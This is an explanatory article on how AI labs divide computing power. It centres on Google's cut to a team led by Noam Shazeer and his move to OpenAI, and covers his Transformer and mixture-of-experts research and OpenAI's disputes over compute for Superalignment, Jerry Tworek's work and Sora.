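# Google's Compute Cut to a Noam Shazeer Team and His Move to OpenAI

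## How an AI lab divides computing power among its teams

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Google's Gemini AI models, had told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favor of another project. He left for OpenAI, a rival company, in June, shortly after telling the team about the cut, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). Nothing published so far shows that the cut caused him to leave. Judging whether it could have requires some idea of what a team at a large AI company does with its chips and who decides how many it gets.

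People in the industry call computing power *compute*. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* defines it to include networking and storage as well as processors, but for a research team it in practice means chips and time on them. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the main supplier. Google buys Nvidia's chips but also designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it uses itself and rents or sells to others.

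Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the state of the art. They use *research compute* to run experiments and train models, and *serving compute*, also called inference compute, to run finished models for users and customers. The largest research job is usually *pretraining*, the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. Later stages teach the model skills such as writing code or answering questions usefully.

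At Google, research, model training, consumer products and cloud customers all compete for one stock of chips. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, want chips for experiments to test their ideas. The division also needs very large blocks of chips for weeks or months at a time for its big training runs. Search, the Gemini app and other products need chips around the clock to answer users. Google Cloud, which rents computing capacity to outsiders, has contracts with customers, including some AI labs whose models compete with Gemini.

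These uses draw on the same hardware. Google trained and served its Gemini 2.0 models entirely on TPUs, and in December 2024 it made the sixth generation of the chip generally available to customers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini*. TPUs aren't perfectly interchangeable, since age and location matter, but one that is busy answering Search queries can't also run an experiment. By June 2026 Google had too few TPUs to sell capacity, host its competitors' models and do its own frontier research all at once, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. Capacity for serving models also ran short. Google capped Meta's use of Gemini, and Meta told its staff to use AI sparingly, according to Constantin (2026), *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, which cites the Financial Times.

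### How Google decides

Google divides its computing capacity among research teams, products and cloud customers years in advance, according to CNBC's August 2026 reporting, which The Decoder summarizes in *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. A source told CNBC that priorities can still shift with little notice.

That account comes from one unnamed source, but other people close to Google have described something similar. An engineer at DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that when something at Google badly underperforms, the company usually responds with a big reorganization and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". In a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives (2026) carried in May, former Google researchers who now run startups said they no longer have to worry about losing access when the company's priorities change. Founders have reasons to praise founding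 a company, so their testimony should be discounted somewhat, but the worry they describe matches the engineer's account.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said in an interview published in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for compute and that Google then plans for its other businesses. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* covers the interview. For Google Cloud, the planners consider forecasts, signs of customer demand and existing commitments. Google plans two to three years ahead, so its 2026 supply reflects choices Pichai made in 2024.

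These accounts suggest that an internal research team can lose computing power more easily than a cloud customer, because the customer has a contract, while the team depends on a plan that managers can change. When Google needs chips for something urgent, an internal team is therefore probably the easiest place to get them. This is an inference, and Google has not described its choices in those terms. DeepMind's priority access to compute gives such a team little protection, because it applies to the division as a whole and does not determine which project inside the division gets the chips. Shazeer's team lost out to a rival project there.

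### Why Google cannot simply buy more

Google has enough money for chips. Tech Brew reports that it might put as much as $205 billion into capital spending in 2026. In November 2025 Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told staff that capacity had to double every six months and grow a thousandfold in four to five years, according to Techzine's *Internal pressure at Google*, which cites CNBC. Other labs want to grow nearly as fast. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

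The firms that make the hardware have not kept up. *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, published in The Economist in April 2026, compares the capital spending of five companies that build huge data centers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) with that of the 50 or so largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment. From 2024 to 2026, including planned spending, the five builders' total rose 190%, from $234 billion to $677 billion, while the suppliers' rose 45%, from $153 billion to $223 billion. The suppliers are wary of overbuilding because they would be left with idle factories if demand for AI fell.

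Chipmaking is the slowest part to expand. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates the production of advanced chips, its best factories already run at full capacity, and a new one takes two to three years to build. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and the three big producers had sold most of their 2026 supply by April. Even ordinary processors have become scarce, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need far more of them than chatbots do. The Economist cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that agents need about one ordinary processor for every GPU, compared with one for every twelve GPUs for chatbots.

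The chips then need a data center and electricity. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-center projects in 2025, by one count in the same article, and a finished building still needs a grid connection or its own generators. In the spring of 2026, though, chips seem to have been the tighter limit. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there were not enough chips to fill the data centers then under construction.

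Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, described the problem of lead times at a conference in October: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Pichai said in his interview that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. Consistent with this, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

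AI companies can buy some computing power at short notice, but at a premium. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reported from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About half of that was under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones. By early June 2026, Google had agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month to use roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is about $8,400 per chip per month, and the capacity was not due to start until October. Such rentals move chips between companies without adding to the world's supply.

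### What a cut does to a team

A hypothetical team with 1,000 chips has 30,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, enough for 20 experiments of 1,500 chip-days each. If the company cuts the team to 400 chips, the team has 12,000 chip-days a month, enough for 8 experiments. A single training run of 30,000 chip-days would then take 75 days instead of 30, assuming the work spreads evenly over the chips, and the team could run nothing else during that time.

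| | 1,000 chips | 400 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-days in a 30-day month | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Experiments of 1,500 chip-days each | 20 | 8 |
| Days for one run of 30,000 chip-days | 30 | 75 |

At the price in the SpaceX deal, the 600 missing chips would cost about $5 million a month, which is very little for a company with Google's budget. Finding 600 chips that aren't already promised to someone else is the hard part.

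How much does the team's research suffer? Probably by less than the 60% drop in experiments, because a sensible team drops its least promising ideas first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that captures this:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

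Researchers supply ideas and code and use compute to test them, so the usefulness of each input depends on how much of the other is available. With the same people and 40% of the chips, the formula gives 0.4 to the power 0.45, or about 0.66, so progress slows by about a third. Offsetting that loss by adding people alone would take a little over twice as much labor. These figures are only a rough guide for a single team, because Tadepalli applies the formula to a whole company and the exponents are a modeling choice. They probably understate the slowdown for a team whose ideas show their worth only at large scale. Such a team can't make up for the lost compute by dropping its weaker experiments, because it needs a single large run.

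### Experiments and final runs

AI labs seem to spend most of their research compute budgets on work other than the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% paid for the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

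The OpenAI figure is a fairly rough estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch took the total from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, when the figures for the last quarter of the year were still projections. It had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread some of the cost. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, assuming that GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

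Even at the top of every one of those ranges, GPT-4.5 costs about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the broad conclusion holds. A subtler problem is that the shares measure spending rather than calculations done. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job, so final runs account for a larger share of the computing than of the spending.

Serving users takes a smaller share of compute than the companies' large user numbers might suggest. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it in 2024, according to the same reports. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that the company estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic has also published part of the split within its research compute for one week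 in July, when safety work took about 6% and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. No comparable figures are available for Google. Pichai did not say in October how much capacity research receives, so outsiders can't tell how large a share Shazeer's team had or lost.

If experiments take most of the research compute, it matters whether they lead to better models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing, has accounted for most of the growth in what models can do in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

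Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about a common Nvidia chip, which in practice reaches 15 to 35% of its top speed in pretraining, 10^26 operations would still take 3 to 8 million chip-days. The hypothetical team with 1,000 chips would need at least nine years.

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his first point, because researchers find better algorithms through experiments, and experiments need chips. Pichai has said that a degree of constraint is good even for AI researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient algorithms, according to 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of Pichai's October interview. A researcher who specializes in new methods may need no share of the largest training run, but still needs enough chips to find out whether a method works and to show colleagues that it does.

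## 2000 to 2025: Shazeer's research, first departure and return to Google

Noam Shazeer joined Google at the end of 2000, when it was still a small search company. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that he had sent in a résumé on a whim and expected to stay until he had enough money to do AI research on his own. Google assigned him Jeff Dean as his mentor. Dean later became the company's chief scientist and led Gemini with him. In 2001 Shazeer built a spelling corrector for search queries, using a simple statistical model of language that he remembers fitting in one machine's memory.

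He then left Google for a few years. He returned in 2012, after he visited his wife there for lunch and happened to sit next to Dean's new neural-network group, Google Brain. Press accounts that give him 21 years at the company before 2021, such as Victor Tangermann's in Futurism, omit this gap. Shazeer didn't tell Patel why he left the first time, so his 2021 exit is the first with a reason on record.

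### The Transformer

Until 2017 the best translation systems mostly used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the step before, so the calculations for a sentence are hard to run at the same time, even on a chip that can do many at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network without recurrence. It processes all the words of a passage together and computes a representation of each word by drawing directly on the others. Nearly all large language models are now based on it.

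The central operation is *attention*. For the word "bank" in "the bank raised its rates", it works roughly as follows. The network turns every word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "bank" with the key of each word, which gives each word a relevance score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. If "rates" gets a large weight, the representation of "bank" moves toward the financial meaning. For all the words at once, the formula is:

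$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by the square root of d_k keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The network runs several copies of this operation in parallel, each with its own learned settings. According to a note in the paper, Shazeer proposed the scaled form of attention, the parallel copies and the method of marking word order.

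Testing all this took very little compute by today's standards. The larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight Nvidia chips, or 28 chip-days, and beat the best earlier results on a standard English-to-German translation test. The hypothetical team with 1,000 chips could do that training in about 40 minutes, even if its chips were no faster. The run took about 2.3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10^26 operations, a threshold more than four million times as high.

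### Mixture of experts

Shazeer's other main line of research aimed to get more out of each calculation. An ordinary "dense" network uses every parameter (a number it learns in training) to process every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Larger models therefore need more computation per token. They also need more training data, so the total computation for training grows roughly with the square of the model's size.

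Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, published a way around this five months before the Transformer paper. They built a layer out of many small sub-networks, called experts, and used only a few of them for each token. The procedure has four steps:

1. A small network called the router receives the token as a list of numbers and computes one score for each expert.
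2. The router converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.
3. The router picks the highest-weighted experts, say the top two, and sends the token to them. The other experts do no work on it.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

In the notation of Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, the output for a token x is:

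$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

T is the set of chosen experts, p_i(x) is the router's weight for expert i, and E_i(x) is that expert's output. The model can have a huge number of parameters while using few of them on any one token.

The router learns along with the experts, so an expert to which the router sends more tokens early gets more training, improves, and then receives even more tokens. To counter this, Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use. In one test, the busiest expert had nearly 18 times the average load without the penalty and about 1.1 times with it. The model's predictions also improved.

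Four years later Fedus and colleagues simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert, although Shazeer had earlier conjectured that the router needed at least two to learn. Their biggest model had 1.6 trillion parameters but did about a seventh as much computation per passage as a dense Google model with 11 billion. Dean said in May 2026 that today's Gemini models include the idea of a very large sparse model, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*.

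### Why such ideas need tests at growing scale

A sparse model that works in a small test may behave differently in a large one, as Shazeer's own research shows. When Shazeer and colleagues trained on about a billion words, adding experts brought diminishing returns once the layer containing them passed a billion parameters. With 100 billion words, the gains continued up to 68 billion parameters. At that size, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 39% below that of a comparable model without experts. Doubling the number of experts beyond that made the model worse. A team with only enough compute for the smaller test would have badly underestimated the gains from adding experts.

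Fedus and colleagues developed techniques for keeping training stable that worked on their smaller models and on the one with 1.6 trillion parameters. The techniques failed on the model that did the most computation per passage, about seven times as much as the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, though it had only a quarter as many parameters. Its training was sometimes unstable, and the researchers did not run it for the full million steps.

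Shazeer called AI "a very experimental science" in an interview, *Character.AI's Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI* (Garfinkle, 2024). He said researchers find something that seems to work and then try to scale it up. Dean told Patel that researchers at Google try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale and then in larger experiments, and add those that still work to the recipe for the final model.

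Shazeer estimated that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has about a 2% chance of working. At that rate, the hypothetical team running 20 experiments a month would find something useful every two and a half months on average. After the cut to 8 experiments a month, it would take more than six months.

Early tests, however, can need little compute. Fedus and colleagues found benefits with as few as two experts, on commonly available chips. Shazeer complained to Patel that everyone wants to run their experiment "at maximum scale", which he called "a human problem". He said a lab gets only one run at the largest scale, and its researchers have to work out from that result what went right or wrong. A cut in compute would probably do the most damage to research like his once it reaches that scale.

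### The chatbot that Google would not release

By 2021 Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had led Google's conversational models Meena and LaMDA, had developed a chatbot and wanted Google to release it, but Google declined. Sundar Pichai personally asked them to stay, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service, but they left late that year. Shazeer described leaving as the next step in getting the technology "out there to billions of users".

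Other accounts also attribute his exit to an unreleased product. Shibu, in *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*, relays this from the Wall Street Journal, and NBC Chicago reported that Google had rebuffed the pair's attempts to push a chatbot forward. None of these accounts mentions a shortage of compute. If anything, leaving reduced his access to compute, since he gave up Google's data centers for a startup that had to raise money for its own.

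Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, later said that the company had been too timid about releasing AI applications, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Google's caution may have had some merit. Fortune (2026) reported that families in several states later sued over harm to teenagers who had used the startup's chatbots, and that the startup and Google settled.

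### Character.AI and the cost of training

Shazeer and De Freitas founded the startup in November 2021 and soon named it Character.AI. Its users create and talk to chatbots that play real people or fictional characters. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. According to Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024), the company trained its own language model, ran its chatbots on it and fed data from the conversations back into training. It therefore had to pay for pretraining and for serving a fast-growing audience. The $150 million was about 3% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

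In a Financial Times interview quoted by EM360Tech, Dominic Perella, who became interim chief executive when the founders left, said that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive" and extremely hard to finance even on a very large startup budget. He also described a split between employees who wanted to build the most advanced models and those who wanted to work on the popular consumer product. Axios similarly argues that the founders needed billions of dollars for training, and that many engineers dislike the work of raising it.

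Character.AI's announcement, quoted by Simon Willison (2024), gave the milder explanation that many more pretrained models had become available to the company. It therefore saw an advantage in using other firms' models alongside its own and putting more resources into the later stages of training. This is compatible with Perella's account, because a company has less reason to pay for pretraining when it can get a good model elsewhere.

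Compute costs probably pushed Character.AI toward a deal, but the evidence is limited. Perella spoke after the founders had left and was defending a change of strategy. None of these accounts includes the company's compute bill or a quote from Shazeer saying the cost drove him back to Google.

### The $2.7 billion deal

In August 2024 Character.AI gave Google a non-exclusive license to its current language-model technology. Shazeer and De Freitas rejoined Google, along with 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees, all from its research team, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the previous funding round. Character.AI remained a separate company under Perella and received new funding as part of the deal.

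Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. Officially the money was for the license, but Tangermann reports that the Wall Street Journal wrote that Shazeer's return was "widely viewed as the primary reason" for the payment. Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars. Google also got the license and a trained team, and had to buy out the investors, so the full $2.7 billion was not the price of one researcher.

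Fortune (2025) reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a formal merger review. The deal required Shazeer to return to work at Google, according to Quartz, which cites Reuters.

### Co-leading Gemini

Google made Shazeer a co-lead of Gemini in 2024, alongside Dean and Oriol Vinyals. The project had begun in early 2023, while Shazeer was still at Character.AI, after Dean argued in a half-page memo that Google was splitting its best ideas and its compute among separate research teams. In the May 2026 conversation that The Transcript Desk transcribed, Shazeer told Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind that building one very large model requires a company to pool people and compute. Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of Gemini's leaders, said in the same conversation that Dean concentrated on hardware, Shazeer on models, and Vinyals increasingly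 on agents.

Google brought Shazeer back specifically to improve its reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. The Decoder judged in June 2026 that those models still trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Reuters relayed a more favorable view that he was a key figure in Gemini's ability to close the gap on ChatGPT. Both may be right, since Gemini could have gained a lot of ground without catching up. Neither outlet names a method or model that was mainly his work, so his contribution to Gemini's progress is much harder to establish than his contribution to the Transformer.

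Six months after his return, in the interview Patel published in February 2025, Shazeer said, "We have plenty of compute." He was talking about how many ideas a leading lab can try and went on to compare the top labs' resources with what the Transformer had needed. The remark is weak evidence of how much compute his own team had, but it doesn't sound like a complaint.

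## 2023 to spring 2026: disputes over computing power at OpenAI

By the time Shazeer joined OpenAI in June 2026, the company had fallen out with several of its researchers over compute. In the best-documented case, OpenAI publicly promised a share of its chips to a research effort, then dissolved the effort's core team ten months later.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the company's Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to do much of the remaining work.

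The plan needed a lot of chips, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount" in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Leike resigned in May 2024, naming compute as one part of a wider disagreement about what OpenAI should be working on. In posts that CNN (2024) reported, he wrote that he disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point". He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", that its research was getting harder to do, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

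*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives more detail from six people familiar with the team. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for these chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The sources did not identify the projects that got the chips instead.

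The team still published some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike's posts, which he wrote under his own name, support their account. Departing employees had a financial reason to keep quiet, because their exit agreements allowed OpenAI to take back their shares if they criticized the company. After the terms became public, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the terms.

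The sources disagreed about when the shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortage began in the team's first days. If that is right, Sutskever's absence explains only part of it, and the team was probably never as high a priority as the announcement implied.

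OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in the same week as Leike's. Kahn does not suggest that Sutskever left over compute, and the failed attempt to remove Altman is a more obvious explanation. At least six other safety researchers left in those months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very powerful AI responsibly, which is also not a complaint about compute. OpenAI moved the rest of the team, which had numbered about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

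Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they were grateful for his work. They wanted safety research to focus on testing the models then being developed rather than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That suggests the refusals came partly from a disagreement about which research was useful, and more chips might not have resolved it.

### What the 20% pledge left open

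Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one counts the compute. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. It was also unclear to outsiders what the 20% was a share of. The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to compute that OpenAI had lined up by July 2023, but the South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

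The table shows how many chips would go to alignment research under each interpretation if a company had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and tripled that number every year. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown at roughly that rate.

| Year | Company's total chips | 20% of all chips | 20% of 2023 stock each year | 5% of 2023 stock each year | 1% of 2023 stock for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
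| 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 900,000 | 180,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,700,000 | 540,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 17,000 |
| Total chip-years | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The most generous interpretation gives researchers 40 times as much compute as the least generous. A commitment of 20,000 chips a year would look huge at the start but would be less than 1% of the company's chips by the fourth year.

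If OpenAI owed the team 20% of its 2023 stock of compute every year, it clearly fell short. If it could leave most of the compute to the end, it had broken no promise by May 2024 and has until July 2027 to deliver. Waiting made some sense, since the plan called for vast amounts of compute only after the team had built its automated researcher. But OpenAI was refusing the team's requests for extra chips while the team was still trying to build it.

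OpenAI also never clearly said who would get the compute. It offered the 20% for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", described the new team as its main research bet on that problem, and expected many other teams to contribute. This wording doesn't reserve the whole amount for Leike and Sutskever, but many readers could reasonably have thought it did, because OpenAI introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence.

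In a summer 2024 letter, available on a US Senate website, five senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute it was devoting to safety research. Altman answered in a public post on August 1 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the senators that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years, according to NDTV.

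Altman's version of the pledge was broader than the original. In 2023 OpenAI had described the superintelligence work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models, such as preventing misuse, bias and disinformation. If that existing work counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target without giving any more chips to the superintelligence work.

### Ranking 300 projects

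By late 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, were ranking the company's roughly 300 research projects every one to two months. In a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said that they go through a big spreadsheet and try to understand each project as well as they can. They then allocate compute, partly to show the 500 or so people in research what the priorities are. Chen said that the hardest decisions involve projects "we just can't fund right now", and that people are "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for GPUs.

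Chen also said that exploratory research gets more compute than training the models themselves, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Two months later, ten current and former employees gave the Financial Times a less favorable account, which The Irish Times also published as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). They said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said researchers working on anything other than language models were often refused credits or given too little compute to test their ideas. A former senior employee said these researchers always felt like second-class citizens.

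Granting a team too little computing power can be nearly as bad as refusing it any, because the researchers spend months on an idea and still don't know whether it works. A lab might miss ideas like Shazeer's sparse models this way, because their full benefits appeared only at large scale.

Competition was a major reason for the change. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent tests. Anthropic's models were also getting better at writing code. Days earlier, Chen had told Core Memory that labs shouldn't get caught up in shipping small updates to get a few weeks ahead of a rival, because finding the next big method would matter much more.

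Chen rejected the employees' account. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that hundreds of projects were exploring questions beyond any single product. Both sides could be right, because long-term experiments on language models count toward the majority Chen described but don't help a researcher who thinks language models are the wrong approach. OpenAI would have to publish a breakdown by research direction to settle the dispute.

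Serving users also left fewer chips for research. Around the end of 2025, Brockman said in a company video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

### Jerry Tworek's exit

Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He had worked on GPT-4 and ChatGPT and had run the team responsible for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He told colleagues in a message that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

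One of those types was continual learning. Today's models do most of their learning in training, before anyone uses them, and Tworek wanted models that would keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already knew. People close to him told the Financial Times that he asked for more compute and staff, that the leadership refused, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing design for language models was more promising.

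Tworek himself gave a broader explanation in an interview with Core Memory that month. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said that OpenAI no longer had room for risky fundamental research. He blamed fierce competition, the need to justify the cost of GPUs, rigid divisions between teams, and pay so high that researchers avoid gambles for fear of losing their jobs. The Decoder's summary of the interview mentions no refused request for chips. Core Memory's episode notes likewise emphasized that he thought OpenAI had become conservative.

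Compute therefore probably played a part in Tworek's exit, but other people have said so more directly than he has. He also praised Anthropic for what it had achieved with less compute and a smaller team, so he evidently doesn't think the lab with the most chips always does best. He thought all the big labs were improving the same kind of model, so a bigger allocation at another frontier lab would help him only if the lab let him use it for a different kind of research.

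It is hard to judge whether Pachocki was wrong to refuse, because the public evidence doesn't show how much compute Tworek wanted or what OpenAI would have had to drop. Chen told Core Memory that reasoning had itself been a "very unpopular bet" when OpenAI committed to it, more than two years before the interview. Tworek worked on it, and it succeeded. His record was a good argument for funding his next idea, but most research ideas fail, even those of brilliant people, and Pachocki had about 300 projects to compare.

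The Financial Times linked two other departures to OpenAI's change of strategy, though neither looks like a dispute over chips. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should respond to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic in January. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025. In his farewell message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company, according to TechBriefly (2026).

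### The closure of Sora

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its AI video generator. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it's pulling the plug on Sora* (2026), Altman told staff by email that the company would wind down every product that used its video models, including the consumer app and a version for developers. ChatGPT would lose its video functions too. The app had launched six months earlier and briefly topped the App Store. Disney's planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI also collapsed.

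OpenAI mentioned compute only briefly in its public explanation for shutting down Sora. AI World's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "as we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI was desperate to free computing resources for its coding and business products, according to Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*. The Economist also reported that OpenAI wanted to use the chips for something more lucrative. Employees said that Sora was using large numbers of GPUs while OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic and Google, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More*.

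This seems hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report from February, in which people familiar with the matter said the Sora team felt neglected and short of resources. The likely explanation is that the app used a lot of compute to serve users, while the team's researchers had too little for research.

Several outlets gave other reasons for the closure. SiliconANGLE cited declining interest in the app. Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that it lagged behind competing video models and didn't earn enough to justify the compute it used. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also turning toward business customers and coding ahead of a possible stock-market listing. According to Fortune (2026), the company had told employees to stop spending time on "side quests".

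These reasons are mostly compatible with the compute explanation. A company short of chips looks for something to close, but the shortage alone doesn't determine which product it chooses. If Sora had earned more per chip than OpenAI's coding tools, the same shortage would have been a reason to keep it.

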